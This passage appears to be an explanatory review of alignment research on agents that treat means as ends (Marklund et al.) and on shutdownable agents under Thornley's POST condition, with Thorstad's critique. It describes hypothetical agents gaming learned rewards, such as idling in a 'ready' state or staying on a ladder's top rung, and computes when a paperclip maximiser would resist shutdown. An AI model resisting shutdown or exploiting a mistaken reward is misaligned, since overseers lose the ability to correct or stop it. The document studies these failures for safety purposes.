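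### Rewarding the means

Training can also turn something that people value as a means into something that the system values for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this mathematically. Let r be the reward that expresses what people want for its own sake. Let V be the value of each state, meaning the total future reward, above or below the long-run average, that the best policy would collect from there. A mistaken reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from shifting and rescaling,

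r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

The main example has three states, which could describe a small workshop. In the first, the workshop waits for wire, which has a one per cent chance of arriving each period. In the second, the wire is in the machine, and keeping the machine ready costs 1 per period. In the third, the machine turns the wire into 100 paperclips, and then the workshop waits again. The table sets the value of waiting to zero and uses a β of 0.05.

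| | Waiting for wire | Machine ready | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value V | 0 | about 97 | about 99 |
| Mistaken reward r̂ | 0 | about 3.9 | about 100 |

The best policy runs the machine as soon as it is ready. A full cycle then takes 102 periods on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per period. An agent that maximises r̂ would get about 1.02 per period from this cycle, but 3.9 per period from keeping the machine ready for ever. It therefore never makes a paperclip and earns a true reward of −1 per period, the worst possible result. With these numbers, this happens whenever β is above roughly 0.02.

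Marklund and colleagues expect trouble of this kind when agents can't often return to the states people want most, but can easily stay in a promising state that is worth little in itself. They say the mistake could arise from a common method that learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. If people also consider where the clip is leading, the method can learn value instead of reward. They prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps that together link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function V plus a constant, so the method conflates reward and value completely.

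The same mistake could turn one paperclip objective into another. Suppose trainers want a high final count of paperclips. They prefer short recordings of the agent that end with a large stock, because a large stock now usually means a large one later. A method that interpreted these preferences as reward for each moment would reward the agent for its stock throughout, so the agent's objective would be closer to paperclip-time. The method might also reward the agent for owning machines, because they lead to paperclips too, and the agent might then refuse to scrap them at the end.

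The evidence from real systems is weaker than the mathematics. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In an earlier experiment, the learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of finishing the level. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as conflation, but they ran no new experiments, and their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They also think their definition is probably too strict to fit real learned rewards exactly.

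### Preferences only between histories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using the structure of an agent's preferences to make it safer. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the number of periods before the agent shuts down. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent without a preference between two options chooses between them at random.

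An agent with no preference between an early and a late shutdown won't give up anything to make one more likely than the other. In practice, resisting shutdown only changes these probabilities, so the agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist. Thornley compares the agent to a customer at an ice-cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

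In Thornley's example, people want to shut down a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. If the agent allows the shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first period and has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a second period, in which it would make two more. If it resists, it makes none in the first period but has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second. The table adds the results for an agent that values paperclip-time, assuming the paperclips survive and the agent counts them only while it is running.

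| | Shutdown after period 1 | Shutdown after period 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production total, allow | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Production total, resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Paperclip-time, allow | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Paperclip-time, resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser of either total would resist shutdown. But for each possible trajectory length, the agent does better by allowing it. An agent that satisfies POST, and won't accept a loss to change the probabilities of those lengths, therefore allows shutdown.

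An agent that values paperclip-time would still care about its paperclips after this change. It would install a sprinkler system if that gave it more paperclip-time no matter when the shutdown came. But it wouldn't give up a single paperclip to stay running and put out a later fire itself.

POST also affects the agent's investments. With some further assumptions, Thornley shows that the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length of its run and ignores how probable the lengths are. The earlier machine takes 20 paperclips to build and makes five per period. It lowers paperclip-time by 30 if the agent shuts down after three periods and raises it by 75 if the agent runs for ten. An ordinary agent would build it only if the probability of the early shutdown was below about 71 per cent. If a paperclip-period counts equally at both lengths, the POST agent compares 75 with 30 and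 builds the machine even if early shutdown is 90 per cent likely, although the expected result is then a loss of 19.5 paperclip-periods.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) develops a reward for training such agents that is smaller when an agent repeatedly chooses histories of the same length. Because the agent can't observe or remember the lengths it chose before, it has to vary them by choosing at random. *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice* (Carissa Cullen and colleagues, 2026) continues this work. Thorstad reports that their agents, which collected coins in small grid worlds, learned to choose each available length almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time each length allowed.

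Thorstad's main objection is that this standard hides a loss of performance. In one of his examples, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, which is enough to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but the trained agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps led to a thousand coins. Thorstad likens the trained agent to a man who reasons that he would be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying keeps him out of jail.

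Thornley had answered a similar charge. The taxpayer prefers being free and poorer to being in jail and richer, but a POST agent has no preference between a long history with many coins and a short one with few, so it makes no mistake by its own standard. This defends the agent's consistency well, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the coins. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and thinks people should first establish that it is necessary. He thinks many agents would heed an urgent request to shut down because they would take it as a warning or care about what people want. A paperclip maximiser might believe the warning, but would care about a catastrophe only if it threatened paperclips.

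Thornley considers how his agent might still prevent a shutdown. For example, it could build a paperclip factory on top of its only off switch because that was the most convenient site. He suggests installing several switches, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

The case is harder if surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose an agent that resists and survives therefore expects to make ten paperclips in the second period. Allowing shutdown is still better if the agent stops after one period, by 1 to 0. If it runs for two periods, resisting is now better, by 10 to 3 in total production and 10 to 4 in paperclip-time. The rule against giving up paperclips to change the probabilities no longer applies, and if the agent adds up the results for the two lengths with equal weight, it resists.

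Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make very little effort to resist and would almost certainly fail. This is less reassuring if the agent is so capable that very little effort would be enough.
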